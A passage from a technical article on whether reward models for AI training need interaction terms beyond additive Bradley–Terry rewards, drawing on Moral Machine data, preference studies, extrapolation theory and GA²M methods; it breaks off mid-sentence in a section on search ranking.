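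The experiment on children is a cleaner test. People chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. In an additive model the two adults cancel, so adding them should change nothing. They were predicted to have no effect when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal, but to make people less willing to save the child's side when it was crossing illegally. The proposed explanation is that people excuse a child who breaks the rules but not an adult who is with the child.

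Of the four differences that the researchers predicted, three were significant. The failure was the dilemma with a girl crossing illegally in the path of the car, where the gap was 5 percentage points (p = 0.152). Of the eight comparisons with no predicted difference, seven showed none and one did, for a boy crossing legally in the car's path (p = 0.013). With eight tests at the 5% level, one false alarm is unremarkable. The failed prediction may reflect a lack of statistical power. The researchers chose the sample size from the original Moral Machine data, where the adult made a difference of 11 to 13 points, but in the experiment the four gaps were only 5 to 8 points. (The supplementary table for the experiment has people saving the child's side more often with the adult present. The paper's text and the original data both have the reverse, so the column labels are probably swapped.)

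A simpler explanation would be that people subtract something for every pedestrian crossing illegally, so a second offender makes a side worse. This would still be an interaction, but not one about children. If this explanation were right, adding the adults would help the child's side when the old person is crossing illegally. Adding them did not help in the original data, which favours the explanation based on responsibility.

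The last experiment examined dilemmas without a crossing signal, in which a man faced a woman or a large person faced an athlete. If people treat a missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing, they should save the person in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for those two cases. They did so for women and athletes, whom people tend to favour, but the rate for men and large people was well below halfway. For example, people saved an adult man in the car's path 14% of the time, when the halfway point was 25%. All eight predictions held, four that the rate would differ from the halfway point and four that it would not. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already want to save.

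The choice of scale by itself produces some of the predicted asymmetry. "Halfway" meant the average of two percentages, but an additive reward adds log-odds. If people saved a man 40% of the time when he crossed legally and 10% when he crossed illegally, the average would be 25%, but the log-odds midpoint would be 21%. The two midpoints are almost the same near 50%, where the rates for women and athletes were. The scale is unlikely to produce all of the asymmetry, because two rates that average 25% would have to be about 47% and 3% to have a log-odds midpoint of 14%.

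### Chatbot answers and emails

Studies closer to language-model rewards are much smaller. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used language models as ten judges, each scoring an answer on one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. They then trained an additive model and a neural network to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. On 2,000 answers, the additive model explained 57.5% of the variance in ratings and the neural network 57.8%. Averaging the ten scores explained 49.8%.

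This near-tie is weak evidence about human preferences. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one character picked at random for each answer. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged the ratings of all 14 instead, the additive model scored slightly higher, at 0.695 against 0.690. The test set had only about 400 answers, too few for either gap to mean much. With so little data, the Moral Machine network would have scored below the additive model it was compared with. Each judge also reads the whole answer, so its score may already contain interactions, as in the compositional preference models.

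*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied real people with a factorial design, which is well suited to measuring interactions. Fifty participants made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Four types of model averaged 59.7% accuracy with the four features alone and 59.5% with all six pairwise interactions added. Three of the four, including a neural network, can learn interactions from the features alone, so adding them is most informative for logistic regression. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.7%, a difference well within the noise for 750 choices.

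The same study shows how easily an analyst can overstate the role of interactions. In one of the models, a random forest, interaction terms made up 61.7% of the total on a standard importance score. Lai and colleagues explain that an effort-times-urgency term is mostly a copy of effort, so the forest can split on either, which spreads the importance of effort over several terms. An importance score measures how much a model uses a term, and a model can use a term heavily even if it would predict equally well without it.

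A similar problem affects the claim by Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, that individually weak features influence preferences through their interactions. They added four features to reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the conversations with an AI assistant described earlier. These are the results for their best model:

| Input | AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | – |
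| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The four features together raise AUC more than any one of them alone. But their separate gains sum to 0.16 and the joint gain is 0.10, so the features overlap more than they reinforce each other. This doesn't rule out interactions, because AUC gains need not add up even when the reward is additive, but it isn't evidence for them. The model's formula contains interaction terms between the text and the features, but Oprea and Bâra don't report results without those terms, which they would need to support their claim.

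Their other evidence is that the features barely differ between chosen and rejected answers. For example, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% to 73% of each group contain refusals. But a feature can look useless on its own and still matter in a purely additive model. If people like long answers, but the long answers in a data set also tend to be less relevant, length will hardly correlate with choice until the model accounts for relevance.

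Better evidence of interaction comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which relates people's ratings of AI responses to features of the response and the prompt. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points on average. This effect grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. On those topics, relevance to the prompt mattered less, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers, 2.14 points on average, was 1.18 points smaller. These are interactions between prompt and answer, which a Bradley–Terry reward can represent. However, they are correlations in ordinary conversations, where long prompts differ from short ones in many ways. The interactions also appear to change the size of the effects without reversing them, so an additive model would usually get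 the direction right.

Missing features may be a bigger problem than missing interactions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a model given only an item's scores on named criteria with one also given the full text. By their measure, the criteria capture at least 85% of shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The scores-only model was a fine-tuned language model that could combine the criteria in complicated ways, so interactions among them are unlikely to explain the shared preferences it missed.

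### When the other options change the weights

The humans-against-animals axis is a case in which an option's value depends on the alternative. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, propose a general model of such effects, the linear context logit. If a person chooses from a set C, and m is the list of average feature values in C, the probability of picking option i is proportional to

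exp((θ + Am) · xᵢ).

The vector θ holds the ordinary weights, and each entry of the matrix A specifies how much the average value of one feature changes the weight of another. In the paper's example, a diner cares more about the wine and less about quick service when choosing among expensive restaurants than when choosing among cheap ones.

Adding A significantly improved the fit for four of seven data sets on choices such as hotels, sushi and cars, and for all 13 data sets on how people form links in online networks. The gains on held-out choices were often small. Tomlinson and Benson measured how far down the model's ranking the chosen option came, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. The average improved from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotel bookings and from 0.294 to 0.266 for alternative-fuel cars, but got slightly worse for sushi. The effects are also correlations, and people who see many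 highly rated hotels may choose more expensive ones because they were already searching for luxury.

In data consisting only of pairs, which is what most reward models learn from, some of these effects are impossible to tell apart from ordinary interactions. If A is symmetric, the log-odds of choosing a over b work out as

θ · (a − b) + ½(aᵀAa − bᵀAb),

which is the difference between two Bradley–Terry rewards that each contain pairwise interactions. For example, suppose that detail counts for more when the two answers are more correct on average, and correctness counts for more, to the same degree, when they are more detailed on average. The choices will look exactly as if detail and correctness interact within each answer. Only the part of A that is not symmetric makes predictions that no Bradley–Terry reward can match. Showing people three or more options at a time would separate the two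 explanations, because the weights would then shift with the third option.

### Why real interactions add so little accuracy

Some of the interactions in the Moral Machine results are strong enough to replicate with new participants, yet all the added features together improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. This is partly because accuracy measures only whether a model picks the more popular option. In the experiment on children, the share of people saving a boy crossing illegally in the car's path varied between 71% and 64% depending on whether an adult was present. A model that ignores the adult still picks the majority choice in both dilemmas, so adding this interaction would not improve its accuracy, though it would improve the Bradley–Terry loss.

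Accuracy improves only where an interaction reverses the predicted choice, as it does with the pregnant woman and the cat. The additive model predicts that people will choose the cat and is right about 22% of the time, while the network predicts the woman and is right 78% of the time. If such reversals made up one dilemma in fifty, this 56-point gain would raise overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. An additive model can therefore be badly wrong in a few types of case even when the network's average accuracy is only about a point higher.

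Those cases matter little for predicting typical choices if all errors are equally bad, but they matter much more when the reward model's scores determine what happens. A self-driving car that killed a pregnant woman to spare a cat would be unacceptable even if the situation rarely arose. Such cases can also become more common after training, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

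Optimisation can make rare errors common even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 100 so badly that it scores above all the normal ones. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, 63% of batches will contain at least one overrated answer, and the developer will keep an overrated answer from each of those batches.

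## Why interaction terms make generalisation harder

Adding interaction terms to a reward model makes generalisation harder in two ways. Each extra term adds some random error to the fitted reward, though this error shrinks as the developer collects more data. The training data may also lack some combinations of features, and the developer cannot learn how features interact in those combinations by collecting more data of the same kind.

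### The cost of estimating more terms

Twenty yes-or-no features have 20 main effects, 190 pairwise interactions, 1,140 three-way interactions and 4,845 four-way ones. A model with interactions of every order has 1,048,576 weights, as many as there are combinations of feature values.

The cost of these terms is easiest to derive when people rate options with numbers and the fit minimises squared error. Code each feature as −1 or +1, so that the interaction term for two features is their product, which is also −1 or +1. Suppose there are n cases, every combination is equally common, and each rating is the true reward plus random noise with variance s². Least squares then estimates a weight by multiplying each rating by the value of the term in that case and averaging the results. This average has a variance of s²/n. Any error in the weight passes to the prediction in full, so q extra terms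 add an expected squared error of

q × s² / n.

Leaving out a term with a true weight of w costs w² instead. If the q terms would together remove a squared error of D, which is the sum of their squared weights, then including them pays off only if

n > s² × q / D.

If the noise has unit variance, 190 pairwise terms that remove an error of 0.05 reduce the total error only when there are more than 3,800 cases. With 1,000 cases, they add an error of 0.19, so the total rises by 0.14. With 38,000 cases, they add only 0.005. Three-way terms that removed the same 0.05 would need more than 22,800 cases.

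Much of this difficulty comes from not knowing which interactions are real. The interaction in the four-cell table moves every cell by 0.5, so leaving it out adds 0.25 to the squared error. If it were the only real interaction among the 190 possible pairs, a developer who included every pair would need more than 760 cases to benefit, while one who knew which pair to include would need more than four.

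When some combinations are rare, least squares still adds an average error of q × s²/n over the training cases, but the error is larger for the rare combinations. Suppose two features are each present in 10% of options, independently. Out of 3,800 options, about 38 have both and 3,078 have neither. If these are the only two features, a model with a free interaction term estimates the reward of each combination using only the cases with that combination. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.026 for options with both features and 0.0003 for options with neither.

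A regulariser, which penalises large weights, reduces the cost by shrinking the estimates. If it shrinks every interaction weight to a fraction k of its estimate, the expected error is

(1 − k)² × D + k² × q × s² / n.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the best k is 0.21, which lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.04. Full-sized estimates would raise the error to 0.19. The best k depends on D, which the developer has to estimate from held-out data. Even with the ideal penalty, most of the error from missing interactions remains.

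### From ratings to comparisons

The calculation carries over approximately to Bradley–Terry models. If a person picks one option with probability P, their choice is about as informative as a numerical rating of the reward difference with a noise variance of 1 / (P(1 − P)). This is 4 for a coin toss, 5.1 when P is 0.73 and 9.5 when it is 0.88. A comparison also involves two options, and if they are independent, an interaction term varies twice as much between them as it does within one option. The requirement becomes

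n > q / (2 × P(1 − P) × D).

The 190 terms that needed 3,800 ratings therefore need about 7,600 comparisons if people's choices are close to evenly split, and about 18,000 if people agree 88% of the time.

Fitting p weights to n independent comparisons raises the expected Bradley–Terry loss on new comparisons by about p/(2n) above the minimum the model could achieve. With 10,000 comparisons, 190 extra terms have to lower that minimum by more than about 0.0095 to be worth including.

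These approximations break down for rare combinations. If an interaction affects only five comparisons, and the better option wins each with probability 0.73, there is a 21% chance that it wins all five. When that happens, the loss keeps falling as the interaction weight grows, so without a penalty the fitted weight is infinite. The formulas are also too optimistic if a few people make most of the comparisons, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

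### When a combination is missing

Now remove every detailed, wrong answer from the four-cell table. The remaining rewards are 0 for a brief, wrong answer, 2 for a brief, correct one and 3 for a detailed, correct one. An additive model fits these exactly by giving 2 points for correctness and 1 for detail. For a detailed, wrong answer it predicts

3 − 2 + 0 = +1,

but the true reward is −1. The error of 2 equals the double difference, which an additive model assumes to be zero. The model expects 73% of people to prefer a detailed wrong answer to a brief wrong one, when only 27% do.

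A random train–test split would not reveal the problem, because the test set would have no detailed, wrong answers either. Ten times as much data would make the estimate of +1 more precise without moving it towards −1.

Adding an interaction term removes the wrong assumption that the effects of detail and correctness simply add, but the data then no longer determine the missing reward. The reward becomes r = a·d + b·c + g·dc, with d = 1 for a detailed answer and c = 1 for a correct one. The three known rewards require b = 2 and a + g = 1. The reward of a detailed, wrong answer is a, which can be any number as long as g = 1 − a. The true values are a = −1 and g = 2, but a = 50 and g = −49 fit the data equally well.

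The regulariser then decides. A common choice is to prefer the smallest sum of squared weights. Its prediction depends on how the developer happened to code the features:

| Model | Predicted reward, detailed and wrong |
|---|---|
| Additive | 1 |
| Interaction, 0/1 coding with 1 for correct | 0.5 |
| Interaction, 0/1 coding with 1 for wrong | 1 |
| Interaction, −1/+1 coding | 1.67 |
| True reward | −1 |

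The three interaction models can represent the same rewards and fit the same data perfectly. None of them predicts a negative reward. In a neural network, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure influence the prediction in a similar way, which makes the prediction hard to anticipate.

An interaction term at least lets a model represent its uncertainty about the missing reward. That reward is 1 minus the double difference, so any uncertainty about the interaction carries over to the prediction. A Bayesian model that starts with a double difference of 0 ± 2 would predict a reward of 1 ± 2, and the developer could see from the wide interval that they need to collect some detailed, wrong answers. An additive model would give a narrow interval around 1.

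A classifier can do much worse when one combination is missing from its training data. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) used data sets such as Waterbirds, in which each image shows a waterbird or a landbird in front of water or land. They removed one combination from training, left the test set unchanged and measured accuracy on the combination where the classifier did worst. With ordinary training, this accuracy, averaged over the choice of missing combination, fell from 62.3% to 43.0% on Waterbirds and from 68.0% to 7.5% on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

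Their own method assumes that each attribute contributes a separate term to the log-probability of the input, apart from a normalising constant. Its accuracy fell less, from 86.0% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 74.7% to 58.7% on MultiNLI. Additivity is only part of the reason, because the method also learns from attribute labels that ordinary training ignores and computes a correction for the unseen combination. Without this correction, its accuracy on Waterbirds with a missing combination was 55.7%.

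Generalisation also depends on how far the test combinations are from the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained over 5,000 image models to recognise attributes such as size, shape and colour. Almost all had perfect accuracy on familiar combinations. In most cases, accuracy dropped as the test combinations shared fewer attributes with the closest training example, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

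### When additive models extrapolate reliably

If the true reward is additive, three cells of the table determine the fourth. Mahajan and colleagues give the general condition for features with a finite number of values. They code each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible value of each feature. The training data determine the reward of a new combination if its list is a weighted sum of lists from the training data, with weights that add up to 1. In the four-cell table, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, as in the sum 3 − 2 + 0.

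If the data include neither detailed, wrong answers nor brief, correct ones, the only known rewards are 0 for brief, wrong answers and 3 for detailed, correct ones. Even with an additive model, these two rewards don't determine how much of the 3 points comes from detail and how much from correctness.

With two features, a developer can check the condition by drawing a grid of feature combinations and linking any two training cells in the same row or column. An additive model can fill in a missing cell if a chain of links connects a training cell in its row to one in its column. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the model's predictions for other missing cells are not guaranteed to be correct.

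With more features, a small share of the combinations is enough. For 20 yes-or-no features, 21 well-chosen combinations determine the rewards of all 1,048,576. If the developer draws combinations uniformly at random, about 870 are enough with at least 90% probability.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the condition applies to differences in features. If the reward is additive, comparisons between detailed and brief correct answers are enough to predict how people choose between detailed and brief wrong ones. The true reward in the four-cell table is not additive, so this prediction is the opposite of the true preference.

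These results assume exact rewards. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a guarantee for models of the form f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each xᵢ is a feature or a group of features and each fᵢ can be any function. Such models can extrapolate to new distributions under two conditions:

1. The distribution of each xᵢ taken separately does not shift much between training and test, though the joint distribution may shift far more.
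2. The covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost a weighted sum of the others.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) describes its result as a bound on an additive model's test error in terms of its training error. It focuses on discrete or Gaussian features whose individual distributions are the same in training and test.

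The three-cell example shows why the second condition matters. If the true and learned rewards are both additive, so is the error e, and the error in the missing cell is

e(detailed, correct) − e(brief, correct) + e(brief, wrong).

If the three training cells have frequencies p₁, p₂ and p₃, the squared error in the missing cell is at most (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃) times the average squared error in training. That factor is 9 when the three cells are equally common. It rises to 104 when brief, wrong answers make up 1% of the data and the other two cells split the rest equally.

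Preference data are unlikely to meet all these requirements. The true reward has to be additive, but people's choices contain some interactions that reverse a preference. Each feature's distribution has to stay stable, which is plausible for new users of the same system but not after training that makes answers longer or more polite. The covariance condition is also doubtful, because good answers tend to be clear, relevant and correct together. Many of the features in the compositional preference models overlapped in this way. A developer can at least check the covariance before relying on the model.

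Dong and Ma's guarantee allows interactions within a group of features, but only if the group's joint distribution stays stable between training and use. If detail and correctness are in the same group, detailed wrong answers have to be about as common in training as in use. The guarantee therefore does not help when a combination of interacting features is missing from the training data.

### When interactions extrapolate reliably

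An interaction that people reveal in one setting can carry over to others if the reward contains no further interactions. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for models that generate data from a set of attributes. The result uses a list of allowed interactions, which must include every smaller interaction contained in a larger one. If the model has no interactions outside the list, and the training data include every combination on it, the data determine what happens in all other combinations.

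The same algebra works for rewards. Let c, d and f stand for correctness, detail and references. If there is no three-way interaction, the reward of an answer with all three is

r(cdf) = r(cd) + r(cf) + r(df) − r(c) − r(d) − r(f) + r(none).

For 20 features with only pairwise interactions, the rewards of the 211 combinations with at most two features present determine the rewards of all the others. These 211 include detail without correctness, the cell missing from the four-cell table, so the developer still needs to have seen that combination.

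The result also assumes that the rewards of the observed combinations are known exactly, and noise grows quickly in such sums. Suppose each known reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An additive model can predict the reward of an answer with all 20 features from the 21 combinations with at most one feature, but the standard deviation of its error is about 2. For a pairwise model that uses the 211 combinations with at most two features, it is about 19. Training on combinations with more features would reduce both errors.

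A developer could commission answers with these 211 combinations, although many would be strange, such as answers that are polite and detailed but fail on the other 18 criteria. Showing that there are no three-way interactions is harder, because combinations of at most two features can't reveal them. Whether they exist also depends on the choice of features. In the Moral Machine data, for example, the useful distinction between humans and animals was a high-order interaction of the raw character counts.

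Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, go further and recover interactions from data in which only one feature varies at a time. Their method, DExtrI, models a numerical outcome as

Y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ · x + hₖ(ε)),

where ε is random noise. The first sum is additive. In the second, each curve gₖ bends a weighted sum of features, which creates interactions.

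The method works because the noise is added before the curve is applied. Suppose that Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where the noise ε has a median of 0. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 multiplies both the median and the spread of Y by 2.72. If x₁ had simply added a constant to Y, the spread would have stayed the same. The change in spread therefore reveals the exponential curve, which gives a median of 7.39 when both features are 1, whereas an additive model would predict 4.44.

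Šola and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time data determine the whole distribution of outcomes for every combination within the observed ranges, if several assumptions hold. Most of them fit preference data badly:

| Assumption | Could preference data satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The data reveal the full distribution of a numerical outcome | Ratings could, but a comparison gives only a winner |
| Each feature varies over an interval while the others stay at a baseline | Possible for length, but not for yes-or-no features |
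| All functions are smooth (analytic), and each gₖ mixes exponentials and polynomials without being a polynomial | Hard to check, and it rules out a simple product of two continuous features |
| Unbounded noise, independent of the features, acts inside the interactions, and their sum always rises with it | No under Bradley–Terry, where the noise is added after the reward |
| Noise enters different interactions at different growth rates | No obvious reason to expect it, though a model with one interaction does not need it |
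| Each interaction involves at least two features, and no two involve the same set | Yes, if the developer defines them that way |

Their experiments are still useful evidence on the choice between additive and flexible models. In two drug screens, they trained models on the effects of single drugs and tested them on combinations of drugs. The table gives the mean squared error, with outcomes scaled by their standard deviation in training:

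| Data | DExtrI | Additive network | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil, 11,856 training cases | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC, 1,363,939 training cases | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The additive network outperformed the unrestricted one in both screens, even with more than a million training cases. It also did better on seven of eight tasks with only 39 training cases each. Each of these tasks was to predict how five settings jointly affect a neural network's error rate.

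The unrestricted network did better than the additive one on some data sets where the training cases varied mainly in one feature but also slightly in others. In predicting aerofoil noise, the additive network had errors between 11.4 and 16.6, depending on training set size, while the unrestricted network had errors between 2.5 and 4.5. An additive model is therefore a reasonable default when the data contain no information about interactions, but its error can be several times larger than an unrestricted model's when the data contain a little.

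### Optimisation and unseen combinations

A language model in training moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that people never compared. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β).

Suppose a question is too hard for the language model, so all its answers are wrong, and one in 1,000 of them is detailed. The comparisons contained no detailed wrong answers, and the additive reward model scores these 1 point above brief wrong ones. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by 148, so 13% of answers become detailed. With β = 0.1, 96% become detailed. Training on the true rewards with β = 0.2 would have reduced detailed answers to about one in 150,000.

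An additive model scores an answer highest when every feature has its most favourable value. If each of 20 features independently takes its better value in half of all answers, about one answer in a million has all 20. This rarity would be harmless if the reward contained only pairwise interactions, because each pair of better values occurs in a quarter of answers. The danger comes from features that rarely or never occur together in the training data, such as a confident tone and a false claim.

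Optimisation favours overrated answers even when the errors average zero. If 100 unseen combinations have the same true reward, and their learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the combination with the highest learned reward is overrated by about 2.5 on average. Extra interaction terms can therefore harm training more than their effect on average error suggests.

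The usual guarantee for changing data weakens in the same way. It bounds the error on the new data by the training error times the density ratio, the largest factor by which any kind of case has become more common. If detailed answers rise from 0.1% to 13%, the ratio is about 129, so with a training error of 0.01, the new error is only guaranteed to be below 1.3. If detailed answers were absent from training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

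Simchowitz and colleagues derive a tighter bound for an additive reward f(x) + g(y), where x is a simple feature and y a complex one. The large ratio then multiplies only the error in f, which is usually small because simple functions are easier to learn. A smaller ratio, for the change in y alone, multiplies the total error. If the error in f is 0.0001 and the ratio for y is 2, the bound in the example falls from 1.3 to 0.07. The bound still requires the true reward to be additive. It also requires the large ratio to be finite, so it covers combinations that were rare in training but not ones that were absent.

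Developers can fill in missing combinations by asking people to compare answers from the partly trained language model. If the model has started writing detailed, wrong answers, developers could collect 100 comparisons between these and brief, wrong ones. The estimated difference in reward would be about −1, with a standard error of about 0.23, which is enough to rule out the additive prediction of +1.

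## Adding selected pairwise terms to an additive model

An additive model misses every interaction, while a model with all of them needs far more data. A compromise is to keep the one-feature functions and add functions of two features for a limited set of pairs:

r(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. Each fᵢⱼ can have any shape, so a term for detail and correctness can reproduce the four-cell table exactly if the data include all four cells. The model cannot represent three-way interactions. People can still inspect it by plotting each one-feature function as a curve and each pairwise function as a heatmap. Statisticians call this kind of model a GA²M, for generalised additive model plus interactions.

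### Choosing the pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced the procedure that many later versions adapt:

1. Fit the one-feature functions, ignoring interactions.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the parts of the outcomes that these functions fail to predict.
3. For every pair of features, fit a crude model to the residuals and record how much squared error it removes.
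4. Keep the pairs that remove the most error, and fit a proper two-feature function to the residuals for each.

A more careful version adds one pair at a time and refits the whole model after each addition, but this is too slow for large data sets. The crude model in step 3, called FAST, splits each of the two features at one point, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. FAST tries all possible splits and keeps the best. In a test with 10,000 cases and ten features, it took about ten seconds, while the slowest alternative took almost a week.

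In the four-cell table, the additive model leaves residuals of +0.5 for brief, wrong answers and detailed, correct ones, and −0.5 for the other two cells. Splitting on detail and correctness puts each cell in its own quadrant, so adding this pair removes a squared error of 0.25 per answer. Pairing detail with an irrelevant feature removes no error, because the positive and negative residuals cancel within each quadrant.

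Comparisons have no numerical outcomes, but the amounts by which Bradley–Terry training pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down can replace residuals. Under the additive Bradley–Terry fit to the four-cell table, these pushes average +0.09 for brief, wrong answers and detailed, correct ones, and −0.09 for the other two cells. The interaction therefore shows up in the same pattern.

Useless pairs also seem to reduce error, because they fit noise. With 1,000 ratings and unit noise variance, a useless pair of yes-or-no features removes about 0.001 on average, but the best of 190 useless pairs removes about 0.009. The developer can guard against this by adding pairs in order of rank and stopping when the error on held-out data stops falling. If the model must handle new combinations, the held-out data should consist of combinations that don't appear in the training data. Lou and colleagues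 instead chose the number of pairs according to the available computing power, using up to 1,000, and report that extra pairs did little harm.

On ten data sets, adding selected pairwise terms cut the additive model's error by an average of 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for classification. Random forests, which can use interactions of any order, had 17% and 21% less error than the additive model. The gains from adding pairs varied widely. The error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6% on letter recognition, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics task.

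Careful selection matters most when there are many candidate pairs. The Gisette data set has about 12.5 million. The error rate there was 3.95% without any pairs, 3.53% with 1,000 random pairs and 2.91% with the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest. On another data set, with fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, adding 1,000 random pairs gave most of the improvement.

### Interactions that the ranking misses

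FAST can miss weak interactions. In a simulation with 11 true pairs, it ranked ten of them highest but placed a false pair above the eleventh. In harder simulations with 100 features, it needed about a million cases to rank pairs reasonably accurately. Correlated features also cause false positives. If longer answers tend to be more detailed, and detail interacts with correctness, length will seem to interact with correctness too. Lou and colleagues found that the weight of one such false pair shrank quickly once the model also included the true pair. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) reports simulations in which FAST missed some true interactions, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular implementation of the method, did significantly worse when features were correlated.

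For reward models, a more serious problem is that the ranking favours common combinations. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and occur in fractions p and q of answers. Leaving out an interaction with a double difference of δ then adds a squared error of

δ² × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

If two flaws each occur in 1% of answers and have a double difference of 2, including the pair reduces the error by 0.0004. For two features that each occur in half of answers and have a double difference of 0.2, the reduction is 0.0025. The second pair ranks higher, although the first could do far more damage if training a language model on the reward makes both flaws common.

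The ranking cannot detect an interaction between two features if one of their combinations is missing from the data. Without detailed, wrong answers, an additive model fits the other three cells of the table perfectly, so the residuals are all zero and the procedure leaves the pair out. Pair selection can therefore help with new combinations only if the data already show how the features interact, for example because the new combination adds a third feature to a pair the data cover.

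### Neural versions

Later designs use neural networks for the one- and two-feature functions. The simplest approach trains a separate small network for every pair. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) proposes sharing one set of basis functions across features, so each function is a different weighted sum of them. This reduces the number of parameters but still requires a calculation for every pair. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that neither approach could run with more than about 100 features when it included all pairs.

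They fix the number of pair functions in advance and learn which features each one uses. Each input to a pair function starts as a weighted average of all the features. During training, the weights gradually concentrate on a single feature, so the model selects its pairs while it learns their functions. With 500 pairs, the model could handle data sets with thousands of features. Unlike FAST, this method doesn't need a separate ranking step, but the developer still has to choose the number of pairs.

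### Separating main effects from interactions

A pair function can represent anything the two one-feature functions can, so the same rewards can be split among these functions in many ways. For example, the model could set the functions for detail and correctness to zero and put the whole four-cell table into the pair function. Its predictions would be perfect, but a reader would wrongly conclude that correctness has no effect of its own.

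Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve this by requiring every row and column of a pair function to average zero. Their algorithm moves any non-zero average into the matching one-feature function, which leaves all predictions unchanged. Here it is on the four-cell table, starting with everything in the pair function:

| Step | Brief, wrong | Brief, correct | Detailed, wrong | Detailed, correct |
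|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Subtract the averages for brief and detailed (1 and 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Subtract the averages for wrong and correct (−1.5 and +1.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The function for detail is now 1 for both brief and detailed answers, so the algorithm moves this 1 into a constant. This leaves a constant of 1, main effects of 0 for detail and ±1.5 for correctness, and an interaction of ±0.5.

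Centring can also show that two interactions that seem different in kind differ only in sign. Suppose one reward gives a point to answers with both examples and references, and another gives a point to answers with at least one of them. After centring, the first has an interaction of +0.25 when the answer has both or neither and −0.25 when it has only one. The second has the same interaction with the signs reversed.

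The averages should weight each combination by how common it is, so the decomposition depends on the data. If nine in ten answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are detailed, the interaction becomes ±0.9 for wrong answers and ±0.1 for correct ones. A heatmap would then show almost no interaction among correct answers, although the rewards are unchanged.

### Requiring main effects first

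Developers often reduce the number of candidate pairs by allowing a pair only if both features already have main effects in the model. Statisticians call this rule heredity. *ILMART* (Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues, 2022) used it in a system for ranking search results. On one data set, the additive model used only 79 of the 136 features, so the rule reduced the candidate pairs from 9,180 to 3,081.

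The rule misses a true interaction in the four-cell table. When the four cells are equally common, detail has no main effect, so including it does not improve an additive model, and the rule then excludes the pair. If nine in ten answers were correct, detail would have a main effect and the pair would be eligible. A weaker rule that requires only one main effect would admit the pair in both cases, because correctness always has one.

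Even the weaker rule fails if neither feature has a main effect. Suppose the reward is +1 for formal answers with no jokes and for informal answers with jokes, and −1 for the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the average reward is zero for formal and informal answers alike, and for answers with and without jokes, but the two features together determine the reward.

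The strict rule is especially unsuitable for prompt features. Their main effects cancel in every comparison, so they would never qualify, and the model would leave out all their interactions with the answer. A developer could exempt them from the rule or, as Lou and colleagues do, rank all pairs regardless of main effects.

### Evidence from search ranking

Search engines face a problem much like reward modelling, because they score several documents for the same query and only the differences between scores affect the order. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, trained additive models for this task. Since a separate function of the query would cancel, they used query features to set the weights of the document functions:

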